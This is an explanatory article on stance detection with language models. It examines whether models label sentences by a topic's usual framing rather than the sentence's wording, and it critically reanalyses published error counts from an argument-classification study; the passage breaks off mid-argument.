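# Topical association in stance reading: when language models answer from a topic's usual framing instead of the sentence

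## Stance, sentiment and the direction of a sentence

Stance detection is the task of deciding from a text whether its writer is for or against something, such as a politician, a law or a claim. Political scientists use it to measure opinion across large collections of posts, and argument search engines use it to sort results into pro and con. Researchers used to train a separate program to do this on labelled examples. Many now give the text to a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of writing to predict text, and ask it in plain English which side the text takes.

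A model can infer a stance from the topic as well as from the sentence. Most of the arguments about the death penalty that a web search turns up oppose it, so "against" is a fair guess even without reading the sentence. The model makes an error when this guess outweighs the sentence's wording and it labels a supporter as an opponent. Describing this error requires several terms that people don't usually distinguish in ordinary speech.

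### Four sentences about the death penalty

A text's *stance* is its position on a particular person, policy or claim, called the *target*. The stance can be for, against or neither. *Sentiment* is the positive or negative tone of a text, whatever its target. Here are four short sentences with their tone and their stance toward two different targets.

| Sentence | Sentiment | Stance toward the death penalty | Stance toward abolishing it |
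| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The death penalty is a just punishment. | positive | for | against |
| The death penalty is a cruel punishment. | negative | against | for |
| The death penalty is harsh but necessary. | negative | for | against |
| The court will hear two death penalty appeals on Monday. | neutral | neither | neither |

Tone and stance agree in sentences of plain support or plain opposition, at least when the target is the death penalty itself. They differ in "harsh but necessary", which has a negative tone and a supportive stance. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same phrase, about an unnamed policy, as its example of this difference.

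Nothing in the sentences changes between the last two columns, yet every "for" becomes "against" and every "against" becomes "for". A sentence has one tone and as many stances as there are targets to ask about. Aldayel and Magdy (2020), in *Stance Detection on Social Media*, put this into notation. In a slightly simplified form, with T for the text and G for the target:

Sentiment(T) ∈ {positive, negative, neutral}

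Stance(T | G) ∈ {favour, against, none}

The bar means "given", and without a G there is no stance to detect. Some sentiment analysis also takes a target, but its result can still differ from the stance. One of their examples is a tweet whose writer is sad that Hillary Clinton lost the presidential race. Sentiment analysis with Clinton as the target gives "negative", although the writer plainly supports her.

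The *stated direction* is the stance toward the target that the words of a sentence express. In "harsh but necessary", it is "for" only because of the last word. The *usual framing* is the most common stance in public writing about a topic, so it describes a body of writing rather than any one sentence.

*Cross-topic Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources Using Attention-based Neural Networks* (Stab, Miller and Gurevych, 2018) provides a rough measurement of how the death penalty is usually framed. Stab, Miller and Gurevych collected 50 web pages on the topic through Google and paid crowd workers to label the sentences. The workers found 1,111 sentences with a reason against the death penalty and 457 with a reason for it, so 71% of the arguments were opposed. These figures describe search results and are weak evidence of public opinion. Anyone who guessed from the topic alone would answer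 "against" for all four sentences in the table and be right about one.

### Why tone is a poor guide to stance

In a film review, tone and stance mostly coincide because nearly all of the praise and complaint is about the film. In politics, however, people can express almost any position either as support for one thing or as opposition to its rival. A defender of gun ownership, for example, can praise a freedom or rage at a law. Stance is relative to a target picked in advance, which may not be what the writer's tone is directed at.

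The best-known figures on how stance and sentiment differ come from the atheism tweets in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016). Crowd workers labelled the same tweets in two rounds. In the first round, workers saw a tweet and a target and judged the stance. Some months later, workers saw only the tweet and judged whether its language was positive or negative. About 60% of the atheism tweets were positive in tone and about 63% were against atheism, so at least 23% must have been both. A tweet praising God, for example, is positive in tone and, by implication, against atheism. In 46% of the atheism tweets, the writer's opinion was about something other than atheism, the highest share for any of the five targets in the data.

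Climate change shows the reverse pattern. Using the same data, Aldayel and Magdy report that half of the climate tweets were negative in tone, while 59% agreed with the target statement that climate change is a real concern. People who agree with the statement can sound negative because they are worried about the climate. Across all five targets, the association between tone and stance had a Cramér's V of 0.12, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (a perfect association). These results come from counting labelled tweets, not from altering tweets to see what would happen.

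Sentiment could still help predict stance within a single target even if the two are weakly associated overall, so Mohammad and colleagues tested how well stance could be predicted from perfect knowledge of sentiment. They converted human sentiment labels into stance labels, treating positive as either "for" or "against", whichever scored better for each target. Even with that advantage, the converted labels averaged 53.1 out of 100 over the five targets, on a scale described below, while a simple classifier trained on the words of the tweets reached 58.0. On climate change, the converted labels scored 34.3, below the 42.1 from giving every tweet the same answer.

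The confusion carries over to language models because "sentiment" is an ambiguous instruction. In *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, Burnham (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B label the same 2,390 tweets about politicians under three instructions, one asking for stance, one for emotional tone and one for "sentiment" with no definition. All three models matched the human stance labels best when asked for stance and worst when asked for emotional tone, with "sentiment" in between. The models are old now, but asking for the quantity one wants still seems like safe advice.

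### How researchers build and score a stance dataset

A stance dataset is a list of texts, each with a target and a label, usually from human readers. The atheism tweets come from the dataset for SemEval-2016, one of a series of competitions for language-processing systems. It holds 4,163 tweets on five targets: atheism, the claim that climate change is a real concern, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton, and the legalization of abortion. Usually eight or more workers judged each tweet, and Mohammad and colleagues kept it only if at least 60% of them agreed. They discarded about 28% of the tweets.

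The instructions let workers infer a stance indirectly, for example from an attack on a rival of the target or from a quotation of someone else's opinion. Workers therefore needed some knowledge of the topic. One tweet says that pregnant women are "more than walking incubators" but never mentions abortion, and a reader has to know the debate to see that the writer probably favours legalization. So it is not in itself a mistake for a model to use what it has learned about a topic.

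Three other datasets matter for the evidence on topical association.

- **VAST**, short for "varied stance topics", is the work of Allaway and McKeown (2020), in *Zero-Shot Stance Detection*, and pairs reader comments from the *New York Times* with 5,634 topics, for 23,525 examples in all.
- **The UKP corpus**, which takes its name from the Darmstadt laboratory of Stab and his co-authors, contains 25,492 web sentences on eight controversial topics, the death penalty among them.
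- **Args.me** is the largest: Ajjour, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2019), in *args.me corpus*, extracted 382,545 arguments from four online debate portals, with a set of rules for each portal.

VAST shows the role of the target most clearly. One of its comments, about tipping in restaurants, is correctly labeled both as supporting a living wage and as opposing restaurant owners.

The datasets differ in what they include between "for" and "against". In SemEval-2016, "neither" nearly always means that the tweet gives no clue to its stance, since workers judged under 1% of tweets to be neutral. In VAST, workers produced only 350 neutral examples, so Allaway and McKeown created most of that class by pairing comments with randomly drawn topics. The UKP corpus uses "no argument" for every sentence that gives no relevant reason. Stab and colleagues give the example of a sentence calling for the abolition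 of all federal wage standards, which obviously opposes the minimum wage but is labelled "no argument". By the same rule, "The death penalty is a cruel punishment" would probably be "no argument" too. Args.me has no middle label. An error rate on neutral sentences from one of these datasets therefore doesn't apply to another.

The human labels are also less reliable on some topics than on others. Stab and colleagues compared their crowd's labels with those of two experts using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. The average over the eight topics was 0.723, and the lowest value was 0.576, for the death penalty.

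The obvious way to score a system is *accuracy*, the share of texts for which its label matches the human one. Accuracy flatters lazy rules when one label dominates. Of the 3,651 death penalty sentences in the UKP corpus, 2,083 carry the label "no argument", so a program that always gives that answer is 57% accurate. *Macro-F1* is harder to fool. For each label it takes the precision P (of the texts that got this label from the system, the share that deserved it) and the recall R (of the texts that deserved this label, the share that got it), and combines them:

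F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the labels. The program that always answers "no argument" has a precision of 0.57 and a recall of 1 for that label, which gives an F1 of 0.73. Its F1 is zero on the other two labels, so its macro-F1 is 0.24.

SemEval-2016 used a variant that averages the F1 of "favour" and "against" and leaves out "neither". This variant can reward topical association, because a rule that looks only at the target can score well on it. One such rule gives every tweet the most common label for its target, which is "favour" for climate change and "against" for the other four targets. Mohammad and colleagues report that this rule scores 65.2 when the test tweets of all five targets are pooled, while the winner among the competition's nineteen teams scored 67.8. When the score is computed separately for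 each target and then averaged, the rule drops to 40.1, against 56.0 for the winner.

### Asking a language model for a label

*Zero-shot* labelling means asking a model to do a task without giving it solved examples. The researcher writes a *prompt*, a plain-language description of the task with the sentence inserted, and takes the model's reply as the label. Allaway and McKeown use "zero-shot" in an older sense, for a trained classifier applied to topics absent from its training data.

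In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) print the prompts they gave to ten models, up to GPT-5.2. In the simplest, the model must label the sentence as an argument for the death penalty, an argument against it, or no argument, without commentary. Another states a full thesis, that the death penalty should be allowed, and requires a single-letter answer. A third places the question "in the context of the ongoing public debate", which points the model toward the writing that sets the topic's usual framing. A short script then searches the reply for a label and counts the reply as invalid if it finds none. In a follow-up prompt, the model rates its certainty from 0 to 100.

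This procedure does not show where an answer came from. The reply is one word, and "against" looks the same whether the model based it on "cruel" or on "death penalty".

### Shortcut learning

Machine learning researchers call it shortcut learning when a system gets right answers by the wrong method. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions.

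Their toy example is a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the experimenters changed the positions, it did no better than random guessing. It had learned to use location and ignore shape, and nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended feature.

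The example also shows why the usual test doesn't detect the problem. The test items come from the same source as the training data, so they contain the same coincidences, and a model can pass using either the shortcut or the intended rule. Only a test that differs systematically from the training data, such as one with stars in the moons' corners, can distinguish the two.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a real case that resembles stance detection. A classifier trained to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. In stance detection, the topic corresponds to the hospital, and the topic's usual framing corresponds to the pneumonia rate. In both cases, a model can often answer correctly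 without using the evidence in the individual scan or sentence.

Unlike the X-ray classifier, which learned its shortcut from its training dataset, a language model under a zero-shot prompt gets no training on the stance dataset, so any association it uses must come from somewhere else. But the scoring works the same way. "Against" is the correct answer for 71% of the death penalty arguments in the UKP corpus, and on those arguments it is marked correct whether or not the model used the sentence. Sentences like "harsh but necessary" are needed to distinguish a model that uses the sentence from one that answers from the topic alone.

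## What the shortcut is and what it is not

A model can make some use of a sentence and still lean so heavily on the topic that it gives the wrong label. A definition of the shortcut therefore needs a quantity that can fall anywhere between ignoring the sentence and using it fully. Call that quantity w, for weight:

log-odds of "against" = log-odds from the topic + w × log-odds from the sentence

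Odds are another way of writing a probability, so 80% becomes 4 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition, and a positive total means "against" is the more likely label. The topic contributes the *topic expectation*, the probability that a model would give to "against" if it knew only the topic. The sentence's contribution depends on how much more likely an opponent of the target is than a supporter to write those words.

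When w = 1, the formula is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, and a sound reader's answers fit it. The *topical-association shortcut* is a w well below 1. The formula describes a model's answers, but the model may calculate them quite differently. The formula also leaves out "neither", which would need a second equation of the same form.

### A worked example

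Take the sentence "I support the death penalty and would vote to keep it." Suppose, for illustration, that the topic alone gives odds of 4 to 1 that the writer opposes the death penalty, and that supporters are 50 times as likely as opponents to write this sentence. Opponents might still write it occasionally, as irony, as a quotation or by mistake.

With w = 1, the odds that the writer is for the death penalty are 50/4, or 12.5 to 1, so the answer is "for", at about 93%. Multiplying log-odds by w is the same as raising the odds to the power w, so with w = 0.3 the sentence counts for 50^0.3, or about 3.2 to 1. That is less than the 4 to 1 against, so the answer becomes "against", at about 55%. The answer changes at a w of about 0.35.

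An equally explicit sentence against the death penalty would get the right label at any w, even zero, because its stated direction agrees with the topic expectation. Such a sentence is *congruent*. A low w can produce a wrong label only when a sentence is *incongruent*, meaning that its stated direction disagrees with the expectation.

Economists fit nearly the same equation to people. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) uses David Grether's 1980 version, which has one weight on the new signal and another on the prior belief. A signal weight below 1 means the person under-reacts to the evidence, and a prior weight above 1 means they rely too much on what they already believed. A one-word label can't distinguish the two, because it depends only on the ratio of the weights. In the example, a weight of 3.3 on the topic and 1 on the sentence would also give "against". The formula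 above fixes the topic's weight at 1, so w reflects the whole imbalance.

### What is known about w in language models

Several groups have estimated weights like w, though none used a stance task. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) showed models a wheel of fortune that gave the prior chance of each of two urns, then told them the colour of a ball from one urn and asked them to estimate which urn it came from. The seven well-known models the paper highlights, including GPT-4, all put much more weight on the wheel than on the ball. Those models are now several generations old.

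The closest measurement comes from Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*. They recorded the odds that models without chat training gave to, for example, Shakespeare against Jane Austen as a speaker's favourite author. They then added a remark about preferring to read social observers, and compared the change in log-odds with the change that Bayes' theorem required. A perfect updater would have a slope of 1 between the two. The ten models in their main table had slopes between 0.30 and 0.48, and larger models were mostly closer to 1, so the 0.3 in the worked example is not unrealistic. But the largest of the ten had only about 15 billion parameters, and Imran and colleagues suspect that part of the shortfall comes from how improbable their evidence phrases were.

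Other results point the other way. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a model that could not see its first answer lost more confidence after contrary advice than an ideal Bayesian would. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that the models' belief changes "rule out entrenchment" and suggest that the first batch of data overwrites most of the prior belief. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), large models roughly followed Bayes' theorem but discounted weak evidence when it contradicted a stronger earlier signal.

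I don't think anyone should expect these to average out to one number.

 

The weight seems to depend on how the evidence is presented to the model. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave nine open-weight models a record of 64 coin tosses, either as a list of outcomes or as totals of heads and tails. They then added sixteen new tosses and calculated how many new tosses the old belief counted as. The right answer is 64 in both cases. The estimates were between 20 and 53 for the list and between 9 and 151 for the totals, and the largest models did no better than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, the estimates were between 58 and 67 in either form. A value of w for stance detection therefore has to be measured on stance sentences, with the prompt actually in use.

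### Five other ways to reach the same wrong label

A model that labels a supporter of the death penalty "against" may have a low w, but at least five other faults can produce the same label. Each row of the table gives a sentence for which the shortcut and one of these other faults predict different answers. The predictions assume that a single cause almost entirely determines the model's answer.

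| Rival cause | Test sentence | Target | Correct label | Shortcut predicts | Rival predicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading tone as stance | I'm so grateful that my state has kept the death penalty. | the death penalty | for | against | for |
| The model's own liking for the target | The city's buses are good and we should keep them. | the city's buses | for | against | for |
| A general preference for "against" | The death penalty is a just punishment. | abolishing the death penalty | against | for | against |
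| Reliance on who is speaking | As a sheriff, I want to keep the death penalty. | the death penalty | for | against | for |
| Misreading grammar | Nobody can deny that the death penalty is unjust. | the death penalty | against | against | for |

"Harsh but necessary" can't distinguish the effect of tone from that of topic, because its negative tone and the topic expectation both favour "against". The test needs a supportive sentence with a cheerful tone, so that tone and topic favour different answers. Tone is a serious rival explanation. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) sorted three stance datasets by sentiment and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-2-70b-chat leaned toward "support" on positive texts and "against" on negative ones. The study compared existing texts, and GPT-4 supplied the tone labels for two of the datasets.

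The same paper describes a "target preference bias", a model's tendency to favour certain stances toward certain people or topics. Li, Zhao and colleagues calculated the recall for each stance toward a given target, then took the standard deviation of those recalls. A score of zero means the model recognised every stance equally well. On the SemEval-2016 tweets, the average over targets was 17.6 percentage points for LLaMA-2 and 22.6 for GPT-3.5. The measure can't distinguish a model that dislikes a target from one that expects other people to dislike it, since both would lower recall for the same stance.

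The bus example separates these under two assumptions that an experimenter would have to check: most writing about the city's buses is complaint, and the model speaks well of them when asked for its own view. Probabilities can also separate these. Li, Zhao and colleagues model bias as a factor that multiplies the unbiased answer, which adds a fixed amount to the log-odds for every sentence about the target. This does not change the gap between opposite sentences. If two sentences are worth 50 to 1 in opposite directions, their odds differ by a factor of 2,500 when w = 1, however much the model likes the target, but by a factor of about 10 when w = 0.3.

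A general preference for one label is also a fixed amount, but it is the same for every target. Reversing the target reveals it, because the topic expectation reverses while the preference stays the same. Prompts can create such a preference. Pietroń and colleagues found that the prompt with a full thesis and a one-letter answer produced more false "for" labels on neutral sentences than their other three prompts. All four prompts were tested on the same topics, so a topic's usual framing can't explain the difference.

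Changing "sheriff" to "public defender" tests whether a model relies on the speaker. The topic stays the same, so a model that answers from the topic should keep its label, while one that answers from the speaker's job will probably change it. The nearest evidence comes from *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media* (2026), in which a language model wrote background information for each tweet. It was told to leave stance out but often included it. On three datasets about people, tweets whose background contained words that attribute a stance got worse labels than tweets with neutral background. This doesn't isolate the effect of the speaker, because the comparison is between different tweets and the background covered more than the speaker.

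Misread grammar may be the most common rival explanation. Pietroń and colleagues attribute about 6,900 errors to contrasts such as "but" and "although", more than to any other cause they list. In one example, the writer professes strong support for the Second Amendment but wants something done to keep guns out of the wrong hands, and gpt-oss-120b missed the argument for regulation. A model that misreads grammar should also make errors on congruent sentences, which is why the table uses "Nobody can deny that the death penalty is unjust", a sentence the shortcut would help a model get right.

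### From a wrong label to a failure to read

The argument that an error shows a failure to read has several steps:

1. The sentence is explicit enough for competent readers to agree on its stance.
2. The model made a *polarity error*: it read "for" as "against" or the reverse.
3. The topic expectation favours the wrong label.
4. None of the five rival causes explains the error.
5. A reader with w = 1 would have given the right label.
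6. So the model gave the sentence too little weight.

The first premise is less certain than it seems. In a pilot check, Pietroń and colleagues had an annotator reread 442 abortion sentences on which GPT-5.2 had disagreed with the dataset's labels. The annotator considered 205 of them borderline and relabelled 90 of those, 83 in the model's favour. Still, 355 of the 442 disagreements counted as real model errors. Most errors in this dataset also involve neutral sentences, so the second premise does not hold for them.

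The fifth premise fails on very lopsided topics. Suppose the topic alone puts the odds at 100 to 1 against a writer holding some view, and the sentence is evidence of 50 to 1 in favor. A reader who weighs both correctly will still put the odds at 2 to 1 against, and so will misjudge a writer who does hold the view.

If all the premises hold, a polarity error shows at most that the sentence had too little influence on the label, not that the model didn't read it. In the worked example, with w = 0.3, the sentence still moved the probability of "against" from 80% to 55%. Information can also affect one kind of answer strongly and another very little. In the coin experiments of Li, Wu and colleagues, a list of 64 tosses strongly affected Llama-3.1-8B's prediction of the next outcome, but it had little effect on the estimates that the three smallest models stated when asked.

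### The objection that expectation is rational

People use background expectation when they read, and there are good reasons to. Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, argued that readers allow for the possibility that a slip or noise has altered the words. Bader and Meng (2025), in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, give the rule. A reader who sees the sentence s_p chooses the intended sentence s_i with the largest value of

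P(s_i) × P(s_i → s_p)

The first factor is the probability that someone would produce s_i, and the second is the probability that s_i would reach the reader as s_p.

"The mother gave the candle the daughter" is an example of the rule. Bader and Meng report that in Gibson and colleagues' experiments, people followed the literal words of such sentences only about half the time. The figure was about 60% for sentences with an extra "to" and nearly 100% for plausible versions. Many readers mentally correct the odd sentences because one missing or extra word would explain them.

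Readers can follow their expectations over the grammar even when a sentence has no obvious slip. Paape, in *When Transformer models are more compositional than humans*, discusses the sentence "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored." Many people take it to mean that nobody should ignore a head injury, although its literal meaning is closer to the opposite. When participants supplied the last word themselves, about 80% wrote "ignored" or something similar. A defender of the model could argue that if human readers do this, choosing "against" for a death penalty sentence is ordinary good reading.

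But the formula already includes the expectation. A reader with w = 1 uses the topic's 4 to 1 odds in full, and the sentence's 50 to 1 odds already allow for irony and slips. The objection is a reason to include the topic's term, but not to shrink the sentence's term. Expectation should decide the label when the words are ambiguous, but not when they are explicit. Three sentences show the difference, again with invented odds.

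| Sentence | Odds from the words | Answer with w = 1 | Answer with w = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elliptical: "The death penalty. After a case like that, what else is there to say?" | even | against, 80% | against, 80% |
| Ironic: "Oh sure, the death penalty has worked wonders." | 2 to 1 for | against, 67% | against, 76% |
| Explicit: "I support the death penalty and would vote to keep it." | 50 to 1 for | for, 93% | against, 55% |

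The elliptical sentence could come from someone angry about a murder or about a wrongful conviction, so the reader has only the topic to go on. In the ironic sentence, the exaggerated praise is only slightly more likely to come from a sincere supporter than from a mocking opponent, so the reader is right to let expectation decide. The objection therefore holds for both sentences. Errors on either kind are poor evidence of the shortcut, which matters because Pietroń and colleagues count about 1,400 errors involving irony or counterfactuals. Only the explicit sentence distinguishes a sound reader from one with a low w.

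Human readers also follow explicit wording more than the candle example suggests. Bader and Meng note that people rarely, if ever, reinterpreted simple implausible sentences like "The ball kicked the girl". In their own German experiments, readers mostly took implausible sentences literally when they were passive or in the normal word order. They departed from the literal meaning much more often when the object came first, which is less common in German.

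The sentence about a candle receiving a daughter also describes something close to impossible, while supporters of the death penalty are common. A writer could still type "just" by mistake for "unjust", since the words differ by only two letters. Suppose that one opponent in a thousand makes this mistake, and that opponents write "unjust" as often as supporters write "just". Even if opponents outnumber supporters 4 to 1, the odds are 250 to 1 that the writer of "The death penalty is a just punishment" supports it.

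Human readers also don't provide a single standard for w. *Multiple Solutions to the Same Problem* found that older adults were less likely than young adults to follow the literal syntax when it gave an implausible meaning. Nor do human-like errors show that a model is reasoning well. Paape (2026), in *What can LLMs tell us about the mechanisms behind polarity illusions*, used sentences like "No detail is too small to be missed" to test models trained only to predict text. The human-like misreading was stronger in larger models, though the trend may have reversed in the largest. He argues that such models can't plausibly infer a speaker's slips, so shallow heuristics or a memorised sentence pattern may be enough to produce the effect. That premise is open to dispute, and he did not test models that reason before they answer.

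### Measuring the expectation before looking at the errors

Explaining an error by the topic's usual framing is circular if the researcher decides what that framing is after seeing the error. Any error would then fit the explanation, because a wrong "against" could be attributed to a hostile framing and a wrong "for" to a friendly one.

Pietroń and colleagues run into this problem when they explain errors on abortion. Across their three best models combined, the most common error on that topic was to label a neutral sentence "against". They suggest that the models associate abortion with opposition. But they also discuss an error in the other direction. The dataset labels the sentence "Some abortions happen because of societal pressures" as "against", gpt-oss-120b labelled it "for", and they attribute the error to "generalized discourse associations". Both explanations could be true, since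 writing about social pressure might have a different slant from writing about abortion in general. But unless each slant is measured separately, no error on the topic could count against the idea that models answer from such associations.

Marijuana legalization raises a similar doubt. The models' most common error on this topic was to label neutral sentences "for", which Pietroń and colleagues connect to a supportive framing. The dataset's arguments, however, are almost evenly split, with 587 for and 626 against. The models may have learned from writing that is more supportive of legalization than these web pages, but showing this would require separate evidence.

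The formula has the same weakness when the topic's term is unknown. The 55% "against" in the worked example came from a topic expectation of 4 to 1 and a w of 0.3. A sound reader with w = 1 and a topic expectation of 62 to 1 would give the same answer. We therefore can't distinguish a reader who neglects the sentence from one who started with a very strong expectation by looking at the answer alone.

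Imran and colleagues avoid this by measuring the prior, the strength of the evidence and the final belief in separate runs of the model. For stance, an experimenter could ask the model in a fresh conversation how likely a writer on the topic is to be against the target, and record the answer before showing it any test sentences. Counting the stances in a collection of texts also gives an estimate that is independent of the errors, but it measures the usual framing in that collection, which may differ from the model's own expectation. The strength of each sentence also needs a separate estimate, for instance from human readers who judge how clearly it expresses a stance. With both estimates fixed in advance, the experimenter can test for the shortcut. If the model uses it, polarity errors should be more common on explicit incongruent sentences than on equally explicit congruent ones, and the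 wrong answers should match the recorded expectation.

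## Errors that follow the topic in argument classification

Pietroń and colleagues ran ten models on two large collections of arguments, counted the errors for each topic, and inferred that the models sometimes label a sentence by its topic's usual framing. They did not measure any such association in advance. They also did not change sentences to see whether the labels would change, so the evidence is observational. But the results cover every combination of model, topic and prompt, which is enough detail to check how far the error counts support the inference.

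### Ten models and two collections

Six of the ten models belong to Meta's Llama family, and three come from OpenAI, including the newest, GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The tenth is a Llama model that DeepSeek retrained to reason step by step. None had special training for the task. Each model labelled the sentences with each of four prompts.

The sentences came from all eight topics of the UKP corpus and from three of the four debate portals in Args.me, which supplied 47,992 arguments. GPT-5.2 and the DeepSeek model labelled random samples of 2,000 per topic or portal. GPT-5.2 had the best average accuracy over the four prompts, with 78.0% on UKP and 91.9% on Args.me. (Voting between prompts raised most models' scores by a few points.)

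The Args.me result rules out a crude version of the shortcut, in which a model gives the same answer every time. Args.me has no middle label, so every wrong answer is a polarity error, and GPT-5.2 made one on about 8% of the arguments. On one portal, iDebate, the two sides are almost equally common, with 6,445 arguments for and 6,603 against. That strategy would be right about half the time, but GPT-5.2 averaged 92.7%, so it must have used the words in the arguments. However, these arguments are often longer than the UKP sentences, and each comes with the exact thesis it supports or attacks, so the models had more information.

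On UKP, with the prompt that mentions the ongoing public debate, gpt-oss-120b scored 59.2% on nuclear energy and 58.1% on school uniforms, although it scored above 80% on both topics with two of the other prompts. Answering "no argument" every time would score 59.2% and 57.6%, so the model almost certainly did that, for some technical reason. Leaving these two runs out for both models gives corrected scores of 78.6% for gpt-oss-120b and 77.7% for GPT-5.2, which reverses their order. The faulty runs also affect the error counts by topic.

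### Which way the errors lean

Pietroń and colleagues pooled the errors of their three best models on the UKP corpus: the DeepSeek model, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.2. For each topic, they reported the most common type of error and its share of that topic's errors. The table shows these alongside the share of the corpus's arguments labelled "against". "Neutral" stands for the label "no argument".

| Topic | "Against" among the arguments | Most common error | Share of the topic's errors |
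| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death penalty | 71% | neutral read as against | 43.2% |
| Nuclear energy | 58% | neutral read as against | 28.8% |
| School uniforms | 57% | neutral read as against | 29.4% |
| Abortion | 55% | neutral read as against | 32.3% |
| Cloning | 54% | neutral read as against | 31.2% |
| Marijuana legalization | 52% | neutral read as for | 33.0% |
| Minimum wage | 49% | neutral read as for | 30.3% |
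| Gun control | 46% | neutral read as against | 32.3% |

The shares for nuclear energy and school uniforms are probably too low. The two faulty runs produced about a fifth of the errors on nuclear energy and a quarter of those on uniforms, and nearly all of these were arguments classified as neutral. Without those runs, the shares would be roughly 36% and 39%.

Pietroń and colleagues infer from this pattern that models associate topics with dominant positions. They draw especially on the contrast between the death penalty and abortion on one side and marijuana and the minimum wage on the other. They suggest that models learn these associations from training data and then assign a stance from "topic-related expectations" instead of the content of the sentence.

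The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems. In every topic, the most common error was to read a neutral sentence as an argument, which is unsurprising because 56% of the corpus is neutral and the prompts ask the model about arguments. Topics differ only in whether the model misread neutral sentences more often as "for" or as "against", so the table amounts to eight yes-or-no results.

The idea that errors follow the majority position among the corpus's arguments on each topic fits six of the eight topics, but not marijuana or gun control. Chance alone would produce a match at least this good about 14% of the time. A general preference for "against" would also fit six topics. The two explanations differ on the minimum wage, where the majority position fits, and on gun control, where the preference for "against" fits.

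The best evidence for an effect of topic comes from marijuana and the minimum wage, where the errors lean toward "for", because a general preference for "against" can't explain that lean. However, a model biased toward legal marijuana and a higher minimum wage might also label neutral sentences as supporting them. Abortion and gun control don't fit that explanation very well, at least if the model's biases follow the usual American divide between left and right.

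Pietroń and colleagues describe many of the errors on gun control as statements in favour of gun access that the models read as opposing it. But the thesis in three of their prompts is "stricter gun laws", so a sentence labelled "for" supports the laws and is usually critical of guns. A model that judged the stance toward guns would answer "against" for such a sentence. This may have happened in one of the printed examples, which argues that shooting back during a mass shooting makes things worse. The corpus label is "for", and the DeepSeek model answered "against". Pietroń and colleagues attribute the error to the word "that", which refers to an earlier sentence the model couldn't see, but judging the stance toward guns instead of gun laws would produce the same answer.

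An earlier version of the study, from July 2025, covered models up to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Pietroń and colleagues found much the same leanings then, including too many "for" answers on marijuana and too many "against" answers on gun control. The leanings evidently persisted when the models changed. But both versions came from the same team and used the same corpus, so any quirk in the human labels would have persisted too.

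In one experimental comparison, the researchers tested four prompts on the same sentences. If mentioning the public debate made models rely on a topic's usual framing, the prompt that mentions it should have produced the most lopsided errors. Instead, it produced the most balanced mix of error types. The prompts also differ in length and answer format, so this is only weak evidence against the association account.

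### The death penalty and its base rates

The death penalty has the most lopsided arguments and the most lopsided errors. Pietroń and colleagues examined this topic more closely for gpt-oss-120b and found that when the model misclassified a neutral sentence, it answered "against" 66.7% of the time. They treat this as a sign of systematic bias.

In the corpus, 71% of the death penalty arguments (1,111 of 1,568) are "against", so the model's mistakes leaned slightly less toward opposition than the arguments did. A model with no topical bias could make mistakes in this proportion, because "no argument" includes opinions given without a reason. None of the four prompts explains this rule, and one uses the label "neutral" for the category.

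A model could look slightly more biased than gpt-oss-120b without ever misreading the direction of a sentence. If its only mistake were treating plain opinions as arguments, and the plain opinions on these web pages divided between "for" and "against" in the same proportion as the reasons, 71% of its mistakes would be "against".

A second pair of figures looks stronger. Pietroń and colleagues report that "for" sentences made up 37.7% of gpt-oss-120b's errors on the death penalty and "against" sentences 21.2%, although the corpus has far fewer "for" sentences. Dividing by the number of sentences of each kind gives the ratio of the two error rates:

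(37.7 / 457) ÷ (21.2 / 1,111) ≈ 4.3

A sentence supporting the death penalty was apparently 4.3 times as likely to get a wrong label as a sentence opposing it. The shortcut would cause this kind of difference, and the make-up of the corpus can't produce it by arithmetic alone.

The figure doesn't agree with the study's own detailed results, which give gpt-oss-120b's recall on the death penalty, averaged over the three labels, for each prompt. The mean over the four prompts is 75%. If "for" sentences made up 37.7% of all errors, the model would have labelled only about 35% of those sentences correctly, and its average recall would be about 68%. The reported recall is higher than the implied recall for every prompt.

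The numbers fit much better if 37.7% is the share of "for" sentences that the model got wrong, and 21.2% the share of "against" sentences. In that case, the gap is much smaller:

37.7 ÷ 21.2 ≈ 1.8

On either reading, the figures include sentences that the model labelled neutral, although Pietroń and colleagues write that it "reversed the polarity" of the arguments. The study doesn't give a separate figure for actual reversals by this model on this topic.

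Even a true ratio of 4.3 would not prove that the model gave the sentence too little weight, because a reader who weighs the sentence correctly (w = 1) also makes more mistakes on the rarer side. Suppose the words of each sentence favour the right answer by a normally distributed amount, with a mean of 2 units of log-odds and a standard deviation of 2. A reader who ignored the topic would then mislabel 16% of the sentences on each side. If the same reader knew that arguments against outnumber arguments for by 1,111 to 457, they would answer "against" in doubtful cases.

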